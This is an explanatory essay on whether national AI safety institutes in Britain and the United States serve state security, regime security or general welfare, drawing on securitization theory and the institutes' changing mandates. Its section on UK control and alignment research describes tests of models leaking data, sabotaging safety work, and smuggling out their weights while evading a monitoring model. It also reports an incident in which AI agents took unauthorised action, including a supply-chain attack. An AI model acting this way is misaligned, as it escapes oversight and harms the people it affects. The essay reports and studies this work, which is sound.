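# Whether national AI safety efforts serve state security or general human welfare

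## State security, regime security and general welfare as aims of AI safety

Since 2023 several governments have set up offices to test artificial intelligence (AI) models. They have also written rules for AI companies and funded research on making AI systems behave as intended. They call this work AI safety or, increasingly, AI security. It is unclear from either name whether the work protects the state, the people who govern it, or people in general. The same work often helps all three. When it does not, a government has to choose whom to put first, and that choice affects what its testers look for and who reads their results.

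### AI safety and the institutes that work on it

AI safety is work to prevent harm from AI systems. The harm may come from misuse, as when a criminal uses a model to write code for attacking a bank's computers. It may also come from malfunction, or from loss of human control, where a system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop or correct it. Chinese has one word for both safety and security, but in ordinary English only "security" suggests an attacker. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (Center for AI Policy, 2025) points out that people speak of aviation safety but airport security.

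Alignment means making an AI system act on a given set of intentions or values, whoever they belong to. Suppose an army trains a model to carry out any lawful order from a commander, a company trains one to refuse all help with weapons, and a censor's office trains one to steer users away from criticism of the ruling party. If each model reliably does what its makers intended, all three are aligned. The engineers could use much the same training methods for all of them.

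A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. To test a capability, evaluators might give a model problems that virologists face when growing a dangerous virus, then compare its answers with those of trained people. To test behaviour, they might give it a task with an inconvenient rule and see whether it follows the rule. Evaluators have to choose what to test, and those who test only for virology will not learn whether the model treats job applicants fairly.

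A national AI safety institute is a government body that runs evaluations of this kind on frontier models, often before release and by agreement with the company. It also researches better ways to test models and advises ministers and developers on what it finds. The British and American governments announced institutes in November 2023. Both began as testing and research bodies without the power to forbid a release.

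### Whom security protects

State security is the protection of a country's territory, institutions, armed strength and critical systems against enemies and criminals. The idea predates AI and is less precise than it sounds. In *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol*, the political scientist Arnold Wolfers (1952) thought that an appeal to the national interest had one fairly clear meaning, that the nation's demands come before those of individuals, smaller groups or mankind as a whole. He defined security as the absence of threats to values a nation already has or, in a subjective sense, the absence of fear that someone will attack them. The list of values can grow, since a country that takes a military base to protect earlier gains then has to protect the base too. Wolfers noted that this logic, if pushed far enough, ends in world domination.

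Regime security means protecting those in power from losing it, including to their own citizens. The textbook chapter *Regime Security* defines it more narrowly, as governing elites being secure from violent challenges to their rule. The wider definition is more useful for AI policy because a government can use AI against critics and voters as well as armed rebels. The chapter finds that threats to regimes in developing countries come mostly from inside the country, and links them to the regimes' failure to provide security to the whole public. Its main example is the Assad regime in Syria. Rulers have a reason to describe threats to themselves as threats to the state, so a law that protects "the state" may protect either the state itself or its rulers.

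General welfare is the safety, rights and well-being of people as such, whatever their nationality and whether or not any state is under threat. The nearest established idea is human security, which the UN Development Programme (UNDP) put forward in its *Human Development Report 1994*. UNDP complained that governments had interpreted security too narrowly, as the defence of territory, the pursuit of national interests abroad or the avoidance of nuclear war. It tied security to people rather than territories, and included both safety from chronic threats such as hunger, disease and repression, and protection from sudden disruptions of daily life. In *Human Security Factor in Mongolia's National Security Concept*, the Mongolian diplomat Enkhsaikhan (2000) lists the main categories of human security, which range from economic and food security to personal and political security.

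UNDP based part of its case on numbers. According to the report's figures in SARDC's *Pause for Thought*, people in developing countries were 33 times more likely to die of malnutrition and preventable disease than in a war of external aggression. Governments still bought arms. *The UN 1994 Human Development Report Presents Concrete Proposals* (1994) repeats an example from UNDP's press release, in which India ordered 20 MiG-29 fighters for a sum that could have given basic education to the 15 million girls then out of school. The comparison shows how much a budget can leave out when a government thinks of security only as defence against other armies, though it does not prove that India needed no fighters.

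*Human Security Now* (2003), the report of the international Commission on Human Security led by Sadako Ogata and Amartya Sen, held that human security and state security depend on each other and that the state is still the main provider of security. It added that the state sometimes fails to provide it and has at times become a threat to its own people. Enkhsaikhan gives 38.5 million battle deaths in all the wars of the twentieth century up to 1987, against 151 million people killed by states in the same period. These totals are rough estimates, but the gap is so wide that even large errors would be unlikely to close it. The *Human Security Report*, a survey of political violence, concludes that defending citizens from foreign attack may be necessary for their security but is certainly not sufficient.

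The same survey criticises UNDP's concept as too broad, arguing that a concept covering both genocide and affronts to personal dignity may help campaigners but is of limited use for analysing policy. That objection also applies to general welfare. Almost any AI programme neglects some part of human well-being, so the complaint that a programme "ignores people" is worth making only if it names a harm that the programme could have addressed but did not.

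### How an issue becomes a security matter

Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. The theory comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, who set it out with Jaap de Wilde in a 1998 book, *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) goes through the steps:

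- A speaker with some authority, such as a minister, declares that something faces an urgent threat to its existence.
- The threatened object is often the state. It can also be an industry, a religious community or the climate.
- An audience has to accept the claim. This may be the public, or it may be other members of the political, military or economic elite.
- If the audience does accept it, exceptional measures become legitimate, meaning steps outside the normal legal and political rules, such as suspending civil rights.

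If nobody accepts a speaker's claim that something is a security threat, the speaker has made only a "securitizing move". Acceptance does not depend much on the size of the danger. Traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorists do, yet governments treat road deaths as an ordinary policy problem and have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and war. Scholars disagree about whether securitizing an issue is ever a good idea, but the theory's description of the process does not depend on the answer.

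Securitization theory is weakest in explaining which audience must accept a threat and how an observer can tell that it has. The review article *'Securitization' revisited* separates moral support from a formal mandate, such as a vote in the legislature. In 2003 the British prime minister, Tony Blair, failed to win public support for invading Iraq, but Parliament agreed and the invasion went ahead. A law or an order is therefore better evidence that AI has been securitized than a speech or an opinion poll. The review adds that some scholars reject the sharp line between normal and exceptional politics. Their objection has merit for AI, because a government can change whom a testing programme serves through a contract or a list of approved readers, without declaring an emergency.

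Companies, as well as ministers, make securitizing moves. When the US government asked for comments on a planned AI strategy in 2025, OpenAI urged a plan that would strengthen American national security, and Amazon wrote that open markets and "technological dynamism" served national security best. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects these replies and argues that such framing turns policy choices with several legitimate answers into yes-or-no questions of national survival. In the Copenhagen School's terms, the companies are the speakers, American security is the threatened object and the administration is the audience. The example fits imperfectly because, in the sentence quoted here, Amazon mentions no threat to anyone's existence, and the measure at stake is lighter regulation rather than the emergency powers that are the theory's usual examples. The replies may be closer to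 ordinary lobbying in security language.

### Four groups of harms

Many harms threaten a state and its people together. An engineered pandemic would kill both soldiers and civilians, and would spread across borders. An attack on hospital computers endangers patients and weakens a system that the state needs in a crisis. Accidents can also threaten both, and the Center for AI Policy warns of models that malfunction while running water supplies, electricity grids or financial markets. A government that cared only about its own security would still have good reason to work on all of these, and the work would benefit everyone. A programme against engineered pandemics is therefore poor evidence of whether its founders meant to serve state security or general welfare.

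Losing a military lead harms only the state. If a rival's army gets better AI, nobody in the country is immediately worse off. People usually argue that the loss is serious because it may lead to war or to rule by a hostile power, and in some cases that argument is strong. But for humanity as a whole, a lead has no value in itself, because one country's loss is another's gain.

Some AI harms hurt people without threatening any state. A hiring model may mark down applicants from one ethnic group, or a lonely person may come to depend on a chatbot and stop seeing friends. Even if this happens to millions of people, the army is no weaker and the government is in no danger. An institute with a general-welfare mandate would ask how many people such harms hurt and how badly, while one with a state-security mandate could ignore them and still fulfil its mandate.

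The last category is measures that protect the state at people's expense. AI lets a police force read every message in a country, when it once had only enough officers to read a few thousand. This may catch some terrorists, but everyone else loses privacy. A system that finds spies can also find the organisers of a lawful protest, so measures meant for state security can end up serving regime security. The problem predates AI. The Commission on Global Governance, an international panel, wrote in *Promoting Security* (1995) that governments had too often used the security of the state as an excuse for policies that undermined the security of people. These harms are easy to miss in official documents because governments rarely list their own protective measures as threats to the country. *The LLM Mirage* (2026), a Berkeley paper on controls on AI weapons, concedes that a state-centred view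 of security "can obscure whose safety is prioritized". It recommends asking which communities face AI-enabled violence and surveillance, and which benefit from the controls.

### Names and slogans

Having "safety" or "security" in a body's name does not settle whether it serves people or the state. In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, set up a taskforce on the national security risks of AI models. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) cites the announcement.

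The word "security" can be applied just as broadly. Wolfers warned that the phrase "national security" lets everyone give a favoured policy "an attractive and possibly deceptive name". One of his examples was the St. Lawrence Seaway, a shipping route between the Great Lakes and the Atlantic. The project was primarily economic, but its supporters spoke mainly of its value in wartime, while some opponents called it an easy target. President Eisenhower defended interstate highways as a way to move troops and evacuate cities, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books. Gasper (2020) treats "security" as a word for setting priorities and not as a thing in itself, which would explain its appeal, since attaching the word to a project raises the project's priority.

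An agency's name is weak evidence of its aims. Officials choose names to please somebody, and staff and companies may infer from a change of name what the government now wants to hear about. But duties, test plans and lists of recipients are much better evidence, and should take precedence where they conflict with the name.

### Five questions

The political scientist David Baldwin (1997), in *The concept of security*, observed that most proposals to redefine security are really arguments about which values of which people to protect, and about how large the threats to them are. Students of securitization ask something similar. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*, a student introduction, puts it as security for whom, from what and by whom. For AI programmes the list needs to be a little longer, because an AI system also acts on somebody's instructions and because so much depends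 on test results that few people see:

1. Who is protected?
2. From which harms?
3. Whose judgment must the system follow?
4. What is left out?
5. Who sees the findings?

One hypothetical mandate reads, "The AI Safety Institute shall test frontier models for capabilities that could help hostile states or criminals to attack the nation's critical infrastructure, and shall report its findings to the Minister for Security."

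The mandate protects the nation's infrastructure and, through it, the residents who need water and power. Any benefit to people abroad is incidental. It covers deliberate attacks by outsiders and criminals, but not a power station failure caused by a model's own error, discrimination, dependence on chatbots, or any use of AI by the government against its citizens. It also doesn't specify whose judgment a model must follow, since the institute tests what models can do and not whom they obey. In practice, the company that builds the model decides. The minister sees the findings, but the engineers at the waterworks see them only if the minister passes them on.

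The invented institute has a state-security mandate, despite its name, with real but partial benefits for the public. Small edits would change that. If the drafters replaced the words about hostile states and criminals with "capabilities or failures that could damage critical infrastructure", the mandate would also cover accidents. If they added a duty to publish a summary, outsiders could begin to check the work. Renaming the body the Institute for Human Welfare would not change any of the five answers.

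Judging a safety effort by its mandate has limits. The mandate shows what a government set out to protect, but staff may do more or less than it requires, and the government's aim does not determine who benefits. A purely military project can produce a method that makes civilian systems safer. A welfare programme can also fail to achieve anything, even if it is well meant.

### What classification means

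Classification often determines who sees the findings. The law restricts classified information to people who have both a government clearance, which normally follows a background check, and a "need to know", meaning that their work requires the information. In the United States, officials grade information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to the damage they would expect from its release, and leaking it can be a crime. A company's unpublished test results may be just as hard to obtain, but the company can normally release them whenever it likes.

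Governments have good reasons to classify some AI findings. A full account of how a model helped to design a pathogen would be useful to anyone who wanted to make one. But classification prevents outside scientists from checking the tests, and the public from knowing whether officials acted on the results. Secrecy can also keep information from people who should have it. The New York Review of Books essay cites the "secret bombings" of Cambodia. The people being bombed knew about them, but they were kept secret from the US Congress, which had the means to stop them.

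## The United Kingdom: from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

The United Kingdom launched the world's first national AI safety institute in November 2023. Fifteen months later the government renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and removed bias and freedom of speech from its scope, while insisting that its work would not change. UK AISI publishes enough about its teams, grants and tests for outsiders to check most of that claim.

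### The remit of November 2023

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched the institute at the end of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised that the institute would explore "all the risks", from social harms like bias and misinformation to the unlikely but extreme risk of humanity losing control of AI completely.

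A paper to Parliament, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave the details. DSIT is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which then housed the institute. Under the heading "Evaluation priorities" it listed four areas for early tests:

- Dual-use capabilities, which have good uses but could also help attackers, for instance in biology, chemistry or hacking.
- Societal impacts, including psychological effects, privacy harms, manipulation, biased outputs and systemic discrimination.
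- System safety and security, meaning how well a model's safeguards hold up against people who try to break them.
- Loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or get round human attempts to intervene.

DSIT defined AI safety very broadly, covering deliberate and accidental harms to anyone from a single person to the whole world, including psychological, social and economic harm. In the same paper, it defined "AI security" much more narrowly, as protecting AI systems themselves from attackers. By that definition, the institute's present name describes only a small part of its work.

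National security was part of the institute's plan from the beginning. DSIT argued that only governments could run tests on national security questions, because the testers need very sensitive knowledge. It also said the institute would draw on defence and security experts.

The institute did some of the promised work on bias. The AI Safety Institute (2024) invented profiles of teenagers with different interests and personalities, then asked a language model to play each teenager's friend and recommend a career. The researchers changed the teenager's sex or the parents' jobs and compared the answers. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. With less affluent parents, the figures were 13% and 74%. The researchers chose careers because biased advice could cost a user money. They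 also repeated an earlier study of image generators with newer models, and found better pictures but the same kinds of stereotype.

### The renaming in February 2025

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that followed Sunak's, announced the new name on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy. His department's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would study the most serious risks instead. It also quoted Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change".

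In his speech, which the government published as *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle argued that the institute's staff should not decide what counts as bias because they were scientists, not politicians. His argument has some merit, since people disagree about which differences in treatment are unfair. But the researchers in the careers study did not need a political ruling to change one fact and measure the effect, and ministers or the public could have judged the result. The institute has kept its research on manipulation, which raises the same difficulty because somebody has to decide where persuasion ends and manipulation begins.

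Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Parliament in a written statement, *AI Security Institute*, that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on" and that other parts of his department dealt with bias. He also kept loss of control in scope, warning that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

### Defence, intelligence and the Home Office

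When the government renamed the institute, it also announced partners for it. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of the Ministry of Defence, would help assess what frontier models can do in sciences with military uses. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, would contribute its knowledge of hacking, as would the Laboratory for AI Security Research.

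A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on crimes such as fraud and the making of child sexual abuse images. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, describes a test in which its staff and government partners wrote requests for help with crime, including one for advice on embezzling from a company without the auditors noticing. They reworded the requests to make a large dataset and put them to a range of models. Another model then graded each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. The test covered only text and single questions, so a criminal who spread a request over a long conversation might get more help.

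In July 2025 the AI Security Institute was still advertising for someone to lead its criminal misuse work. It has since published its approach to AI-generated child abuse images and a method for measuring how much models help with fraud. Victims of these crimes benefit whether or not the state is in danger, so this part of the "security" programme also serves general welfare.

The institute's leadership moved closer to the centre of government and to the intelligence agencies. Its interim director in mid-2026, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, according to the AI Security Institute. By late 2026 the institute was part of the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates government business. Jade Leung became both the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the prime minister's AI Taskforce, as the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade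 Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

### Did the work change?

The comparison below uses the institute's 2024 plans, its 2025 research agenda and *Updates on AISI's work*, its list of posts up to October 2026.

| Subject | Before the renaming | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological and cyber misuse | A main subject from the start | Still a main subject |
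| Other crime | No separate team | Criminal misuse team |
| Loss of control | Tests of autonomous systems | More tests, plus research on control and alignment |
| Influence on people's views and feelings | Part of "societal impacts" | A research area of its own |
| Effects on jobs, markets and public services | Grants for outside researchers | Societal resilience team, new in 2025 |
| Bias and discrimination | Study published in February 2024 | Out of scope |

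The government's claim of continuity holds up fairly well. The institute's first technical results, published in May 2024, nine months before the renaming, covered cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. They did not cover bias. The institute had largely stopped publishing work on bias a year before Kyle ruled it out. Since the February 2024 study, no post on the institute's list has had bias or discrimination as its stated subject, under either name.

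The institute's research on social and emotional effects grew after the renaming. It had hired Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, in early 2024 to lead its societal impacts work, and he was still a research director in 2026. Its blog has one post labelled "Human Influence" from before the renaming and four from after. The later posts cover the information chatbots give voters, how models persuade people, why they flatter users and whether they disclose that they are AI when asked. The persuasion study appeared in the journal *Science*.

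Some of this research has little to do with hostile states or criminals. The 2025 agenda covers one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots and whether taking a model's advice on health, relationships or careers leaves people better or worse off. One experiment measures how well a model can deceive people and read their intentions. People and chatbots play a game in which a detective tries to work out another player's gender by chatting with them, and that player may be lying. The AI Security Institute set up its societal resilience team partly because chatbots had influenced young people towards self-harm and schools were struggling with AI tools that undermined learning.

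The institute's agenda is unclear about whether such work fits its security mandate. In one passage, the institute gives priority to risks that could cause severe and widespread harm "or" threaten national security. In another, it describes its chosen risks as ones that could cause such harm "and" threaten national security. Emotional dependence on chatbots among millions of people qualifies under the first wording but probably not under the second. The research programme follows the broader wording, but a minister who wanted to cut the work on social risks could cite the narrower one.

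The institute's grants changed more in purpose than in size. In October 2024 it offered up to £200,000 each for research on "systemic AI safety", and it announced 20 winners in April 2025, after the renaming. The first fund created under the new name had the same maximum grant. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* lists the fund's aims as protecting critical industries, preventing misuse and keeping AI systems under human oversight and control.

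The whole institute also grew, from about two dozen researchers in February 2024 to more than 100 technical staff by mid-2026, when its budget was £66 million a year. Blog posts cannot show how that money is divided between subjects. The social research may have grown while its share of the budget fell.

### Control and alignment

UK AISI divides its work on preventing loss of control into control research and alignment research. Control researchers assume that a model may have bad aims and look for ways to stop it from doing damage, such as having a second model monitor it or limiting what it can access. Alignment researchers look for ways to build models that do not try to cause harm.

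For the first problem, the institute has built copies of the software environments that AI companies use, to test whether a model can leak data or sabotage safety work without being caught. It also built a benchmark of 50 tasks related to a model's ability to copy itself across the internet. In one task, the model must smuggle out model weights, the numbers that make an AI model work, while doing a legitimate job and without alerting another model that is monitoring it.

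The alignment team began with honesty, reasoning that a deceptive system could hide the information people need to judge whether it is safe. The researchers try to prove that if a training process has converged, meaning it has settled into a stable result, the system will have a certain property, such as telling the truth about some class of questions. They also need experimental evidence that real training converges, because otherwise the proof cannot be applied to the models companies sell.

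The Alignment Project, an international grant programme, funds outside researchers to do this work. In February 2026 it announced its first 60 projects, with £27 million in total funding from the institute and its partners. That is equal to about two-fifths of the institute's annual budget.

In 2026, during a routine cyber test at UK AISI, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident and in October published an investigation of why one model, Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software or services that others rely on. That month, ministers said they would consider covering loss of control in a bill on the cyber security of essential services such as hospitals, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

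The institute's directors then wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November to warn that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They called themselves "highly uncertain" about this, in a passage that Burnham read to a parliamentary committee (reproduced in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

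This work protects both the state and its people, as a programme against engineered pandemics would, so it reveals little about the government's motive. It does show that the institute did not limit itself to military and criminal threats after it was renamed.

### Objections to the renaming

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on AI and society, was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the AI Security Institute's scope. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he cited scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for such harms.

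In response, a DSIT spokesperson told UKTN that bias and freedom of speech "have never been priorities for the Institute" (*AI Safety Institute rebrand is a ‘downgrade’ of ethics standards*). Kyle (2025) also wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that his department was handling those subjects through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on solutions to discrimination, and through its programme on AI assurance, meaning checks that organisations are adopting AI safely.

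The first answer is wrong, because DSIT itself listed biased outputs and discrimination under "Evaluation priorities" in 2023. A fair claim would have been that bias was never a main priority. The second answer is better, since one institute need not do everything. But UK AISI tests leading models before release, and Kyle did not say that either of the other programmes could do so. If nobody checks for bias at that stage, regulators and users have to find it after the model is in use.

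Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics. He argued in particular that if the government stopped asking what data companies use to train their models, it would leave those decisions to the most powerful internet platforms. DSIT gave UKTN the same reply about priorities and added that it was still tackling bias by supporting the market and regulators. That reply did not address training data, although the institute's founders had proposed developing techniques to analyse it for bias.

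Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, saw the Dstl partnership as a sign that Britain was turning to military uses of frontier AI, which AI Now considers a security risk in themselves. She welcomed the prospect of scrutiny but feared that a superficial check would clear the systems before they were ready. She also wanted the evaluators kept separate from industry partnerships.

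The government replied that bias was never a priority and belongs to other bodies, but this does not answer the objection. UK AISI can point out that it never certifies a model as safe. Khlaaf has the stronger case on independence. The press release that announced the renaming also announced a partnership between the government and Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, to find uses for AI in public services. A different government unit handled that agreement, but ministers now had a stake in the company's success.

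### The five questions applied to UK AISI

The government has twice changed its description of who is protected. In 2023 it was "the UK and humanity". In Munich, Kyle spoke of risks "to our country", and his press release promised protection for British citizens and those of allies. In November 2026 Burnham called for an international agreement to keep humans in control of AI and offered the institute's expertise to other countries, according to the Prime Minister's Office (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). His office added that the Budget had put another £500 million into testing frontier models, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The sum is not broken down, so UK AISI's share is unclear.

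The harms in scope are weapons, cyber attacks, crime, loss of control, manipulation and some large-scale social disruption. This scope is much wider than that of the hypothetical state-security mandate in the previous section, which did not cover accidents or dependence on chatbots.

The first of Burnham's four proposed guardrails is that "AI does what we want", which leaves open who "we" are, and so whose judgment a model must follow. In practice the companies decide. UK AISI influences them by reporting where models fail to refuse criminal requests, and government officials help to choose those requests. The institute cannot compel a company to do anything, including hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it depends on the companies' goodwill. That goodwill looked less secure after the White House asked the companies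 in September 2026 to withhold new models from the institute, though it regained access after 17 days.

Bias and freedom of speech are the declared omissions, but there are also undeclared ones. In her foreword to the 2023 paper, the technology secretary Michelle Donelan warned that AI could concentrate "unaccountable power into the hands of a few". None of the six risk areas in the 2025 agenda names that danger, or a government's use of AI to watch its own citizens. There is no sign that UK AISI serves regime security, but it does not appear to study threats the state poses to the public either.

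UK AISI shares its findings with different audiences depending on the subject. It publishes a good deal, including research papers, software that other testers can use and the report on its own incident. It has also withheld information under both names. In 2024 it kept its detailed methods confidential to stop anyone gaming the tests, and it planned to publish only some of its results. The 2025 agenda leaves out details of its work on dual-use science, and Kyle said in Munich that test results for models from around the world would go to allies but not to the public.

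## The United States: what the federal testing centre is told to look for

The American counterpart of UK AISI has had three names in three years. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has always been part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. The 2025 renaming came with a new list of duties, most of them about national security and foreign competition.

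### Three mandates compared

The table compares the centre's duties in the Department of Commerce's founding announcement (2023), the department's June 2025 *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which gives the current ones.

| | AI Safety Institute, 2023 | CAISI, June 2025 | CAISSI, autumn 2026 |
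|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "AI safety and trust" | "Harnessing and securing the potential" of commercial AI | Same, with "SI" for "AI" |
| Harms | "Emerging AI risks" and "known impacts" | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" | Same |
| Foreign models | Not mentioned | Capabilities, adoption, hidden backdoors and "malign foreign influence" | Same |
| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
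| Partners | Academia, industry, government, civil society | Industry, the Pentagon, other departments, intelligence agencies | Same |
| Work abroad | Coordination with allies' institutes | Resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation; US "dominance" of standards | Same |

The last column is nearly empty because Trump ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reported. NIST made that change and stopped naming its Information Technology Laboratory as a partner in standards work, but kept all six duties.

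The word "demonstrable" rules out very little in practice, although it seems to exclude speculative dangers such as loss of control. The British careers study demonstrated bias in a language model, and UK AISI's 2026 incident demonstrated that AI agents can act against real people without permission. Another phrase in the same duty excludes bias by limiting these evaluations to capabilities that "may pose risks to national security". A hiring model that marks down one ethnic group poses no such risk. CAISI can study loss of control without a new mandate because a model that escapes its operators might pose one. By early December 2026, according to NIST, the centre had published practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train and evaluate advanced models.

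Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained in June 2025 that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but gave no example. But when he then listed the centre's duties, he used national security to decide which capabilities it should evaluate.

The centre's international duties have little to do with testing. It must guard against "unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help to secure American dominance of international standards. The office that looks for faults in AI models therefore also has to defend their makers against foreign regulators it considers too strict. Some foreign rules protect people from faulty products, and Americans may benefit too if a company fixes a fault in every country.

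National advantage was already an aim before 2025. When Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, announced the institute, she spoke of technological progress "for the common good" but also of making the United States a global leader in responsible AI. Observers disagreed about how much the renaming changed. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presented the core mission as continuing under a new name. MacKenzie is right about tests for dangerous capabilities, which continued. But Carvao's reading is better on the founders' work on "known impacts" and their partnership with civil society, because nothing in the 2025 duties replaces either.

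### Fairness and fake content

NIST had begun to drop subjects from the institute's work before it changed the institute's name. In March 2025 it sent new instructions to the institute's outside scientists. The instructions no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills NIST expected, as Wired reported in *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*. NIST also removed the task of developing tools to label AI-generated content and trace its origin. It asked the scientists to give priority to "reducing ideological bias", for the sake of human flourishing and economic competitiveness.

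The institute's founders had made authenticating AI-generated content one of its main tasks. It is missing from both the March instructions and the June duties, so the omission was probably deliberate. Authentication tools would mainly help ordinary people, such as someone who gets a call in a relative's cloned voice asking for money. They would also help a state expose a forged speech by its president, so a government interested only in state security would still have had a reason to keep the task.

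In *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*, Smith (2025) traced the new wording to a January 2025 order from Trump that called for AI free from "engineered social agendas". Smith objected that AI bias is a scientific matter, not an ideological one, and the same objection applies to Kyle's argument that bias is a matter for politicians.

### The order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an order about the large language models, the systems behind chatbots, that federal agencies buy. Under the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), these models must follow two principles:

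- Truth-seeking: models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality: models must be nonpartisan and must not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

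If a vendor breaks these terms and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) turned the order into instructions for agencies. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending and procurement. His memo requires vendors to measure and disclose political bias in their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their internal policies (Government Executive, 2025). In May, the Department of Energy (2026) told its contracting staff to apply the principles to all new solicitations and orders for language models.

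Parts of the order protect citizens. One of its examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and America's Founding Fathers. A pupil who asks for a picture of the Founding Fathers is better off with an accurate one, and anyone who consults a government chatbot benefits if its answers flag uncertainty. The order also counts discrimination by race or sex as part of DEI, so a biased hiring model might break its terms. Under a standard clause, however, the order creates no right that a citizen could enforce in court, which leaves enforcement to the agencies.

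The case that targeting ideological bias in AI protects the state is weak. Trump wrote that DEI "poses an existential threat to reliable AI", which is the language of a securitizing move, with reliable AI as the thing under threat. Yet he also told the budget office to make exceptions for national security systems "as appropriate". If ideological bias in AI endangered the country, the armed forces and intelligence agencies would have the strongest reason to avoid it.

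The order fits the interests of those in office better. At the signing, Trump said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models (Michigan Public, 2025). The order names only one dogma, DEI, and defines it to include "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", which social scientists study with evidence. It does not list any of the administration's own beliefs as a possible source of bias. Agency heads, most of whom the president can dismiss at will, judge whether a vendor has complied.

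*How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025), from the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, argues that companies would have to conform to the administration's ideology. It says the public would also be affected, because companies sell much the same models to agencies and consumers. It adds that officials could use the order's vague wording to make companies suppress reports of leaks or conflicts of interest. The Brennan Center published the piece nine days after the order was signed, so these claims were predictions. The piece also acknowledges that the order gives vendors leeway in how they comply.

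The order seems mainly to serve the political preferences of the people in office, with some benefit to users. It does not amount to regime security, since nothing in it stops a model from criticising the president or helping an opponent to campaign. It would serve voters of every party if agencies tested for slant in either direction, but only one side if they tested for DEI alone. CAISI may become involved, because it has agreed to help the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, evaluate AI that agencies want to buy.

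### The TRAINS task force and the company agreements

The task force that the institute set up in November 2024 is called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. The institute chaired it. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members came from:

- the Pentagon, including the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications
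- the Department of Energy, with ten national laboratories
- the civilian cyber security agency and its parent, the Department of Homeland Security
- the National Institutes of Health, which fund and carry out medical research.

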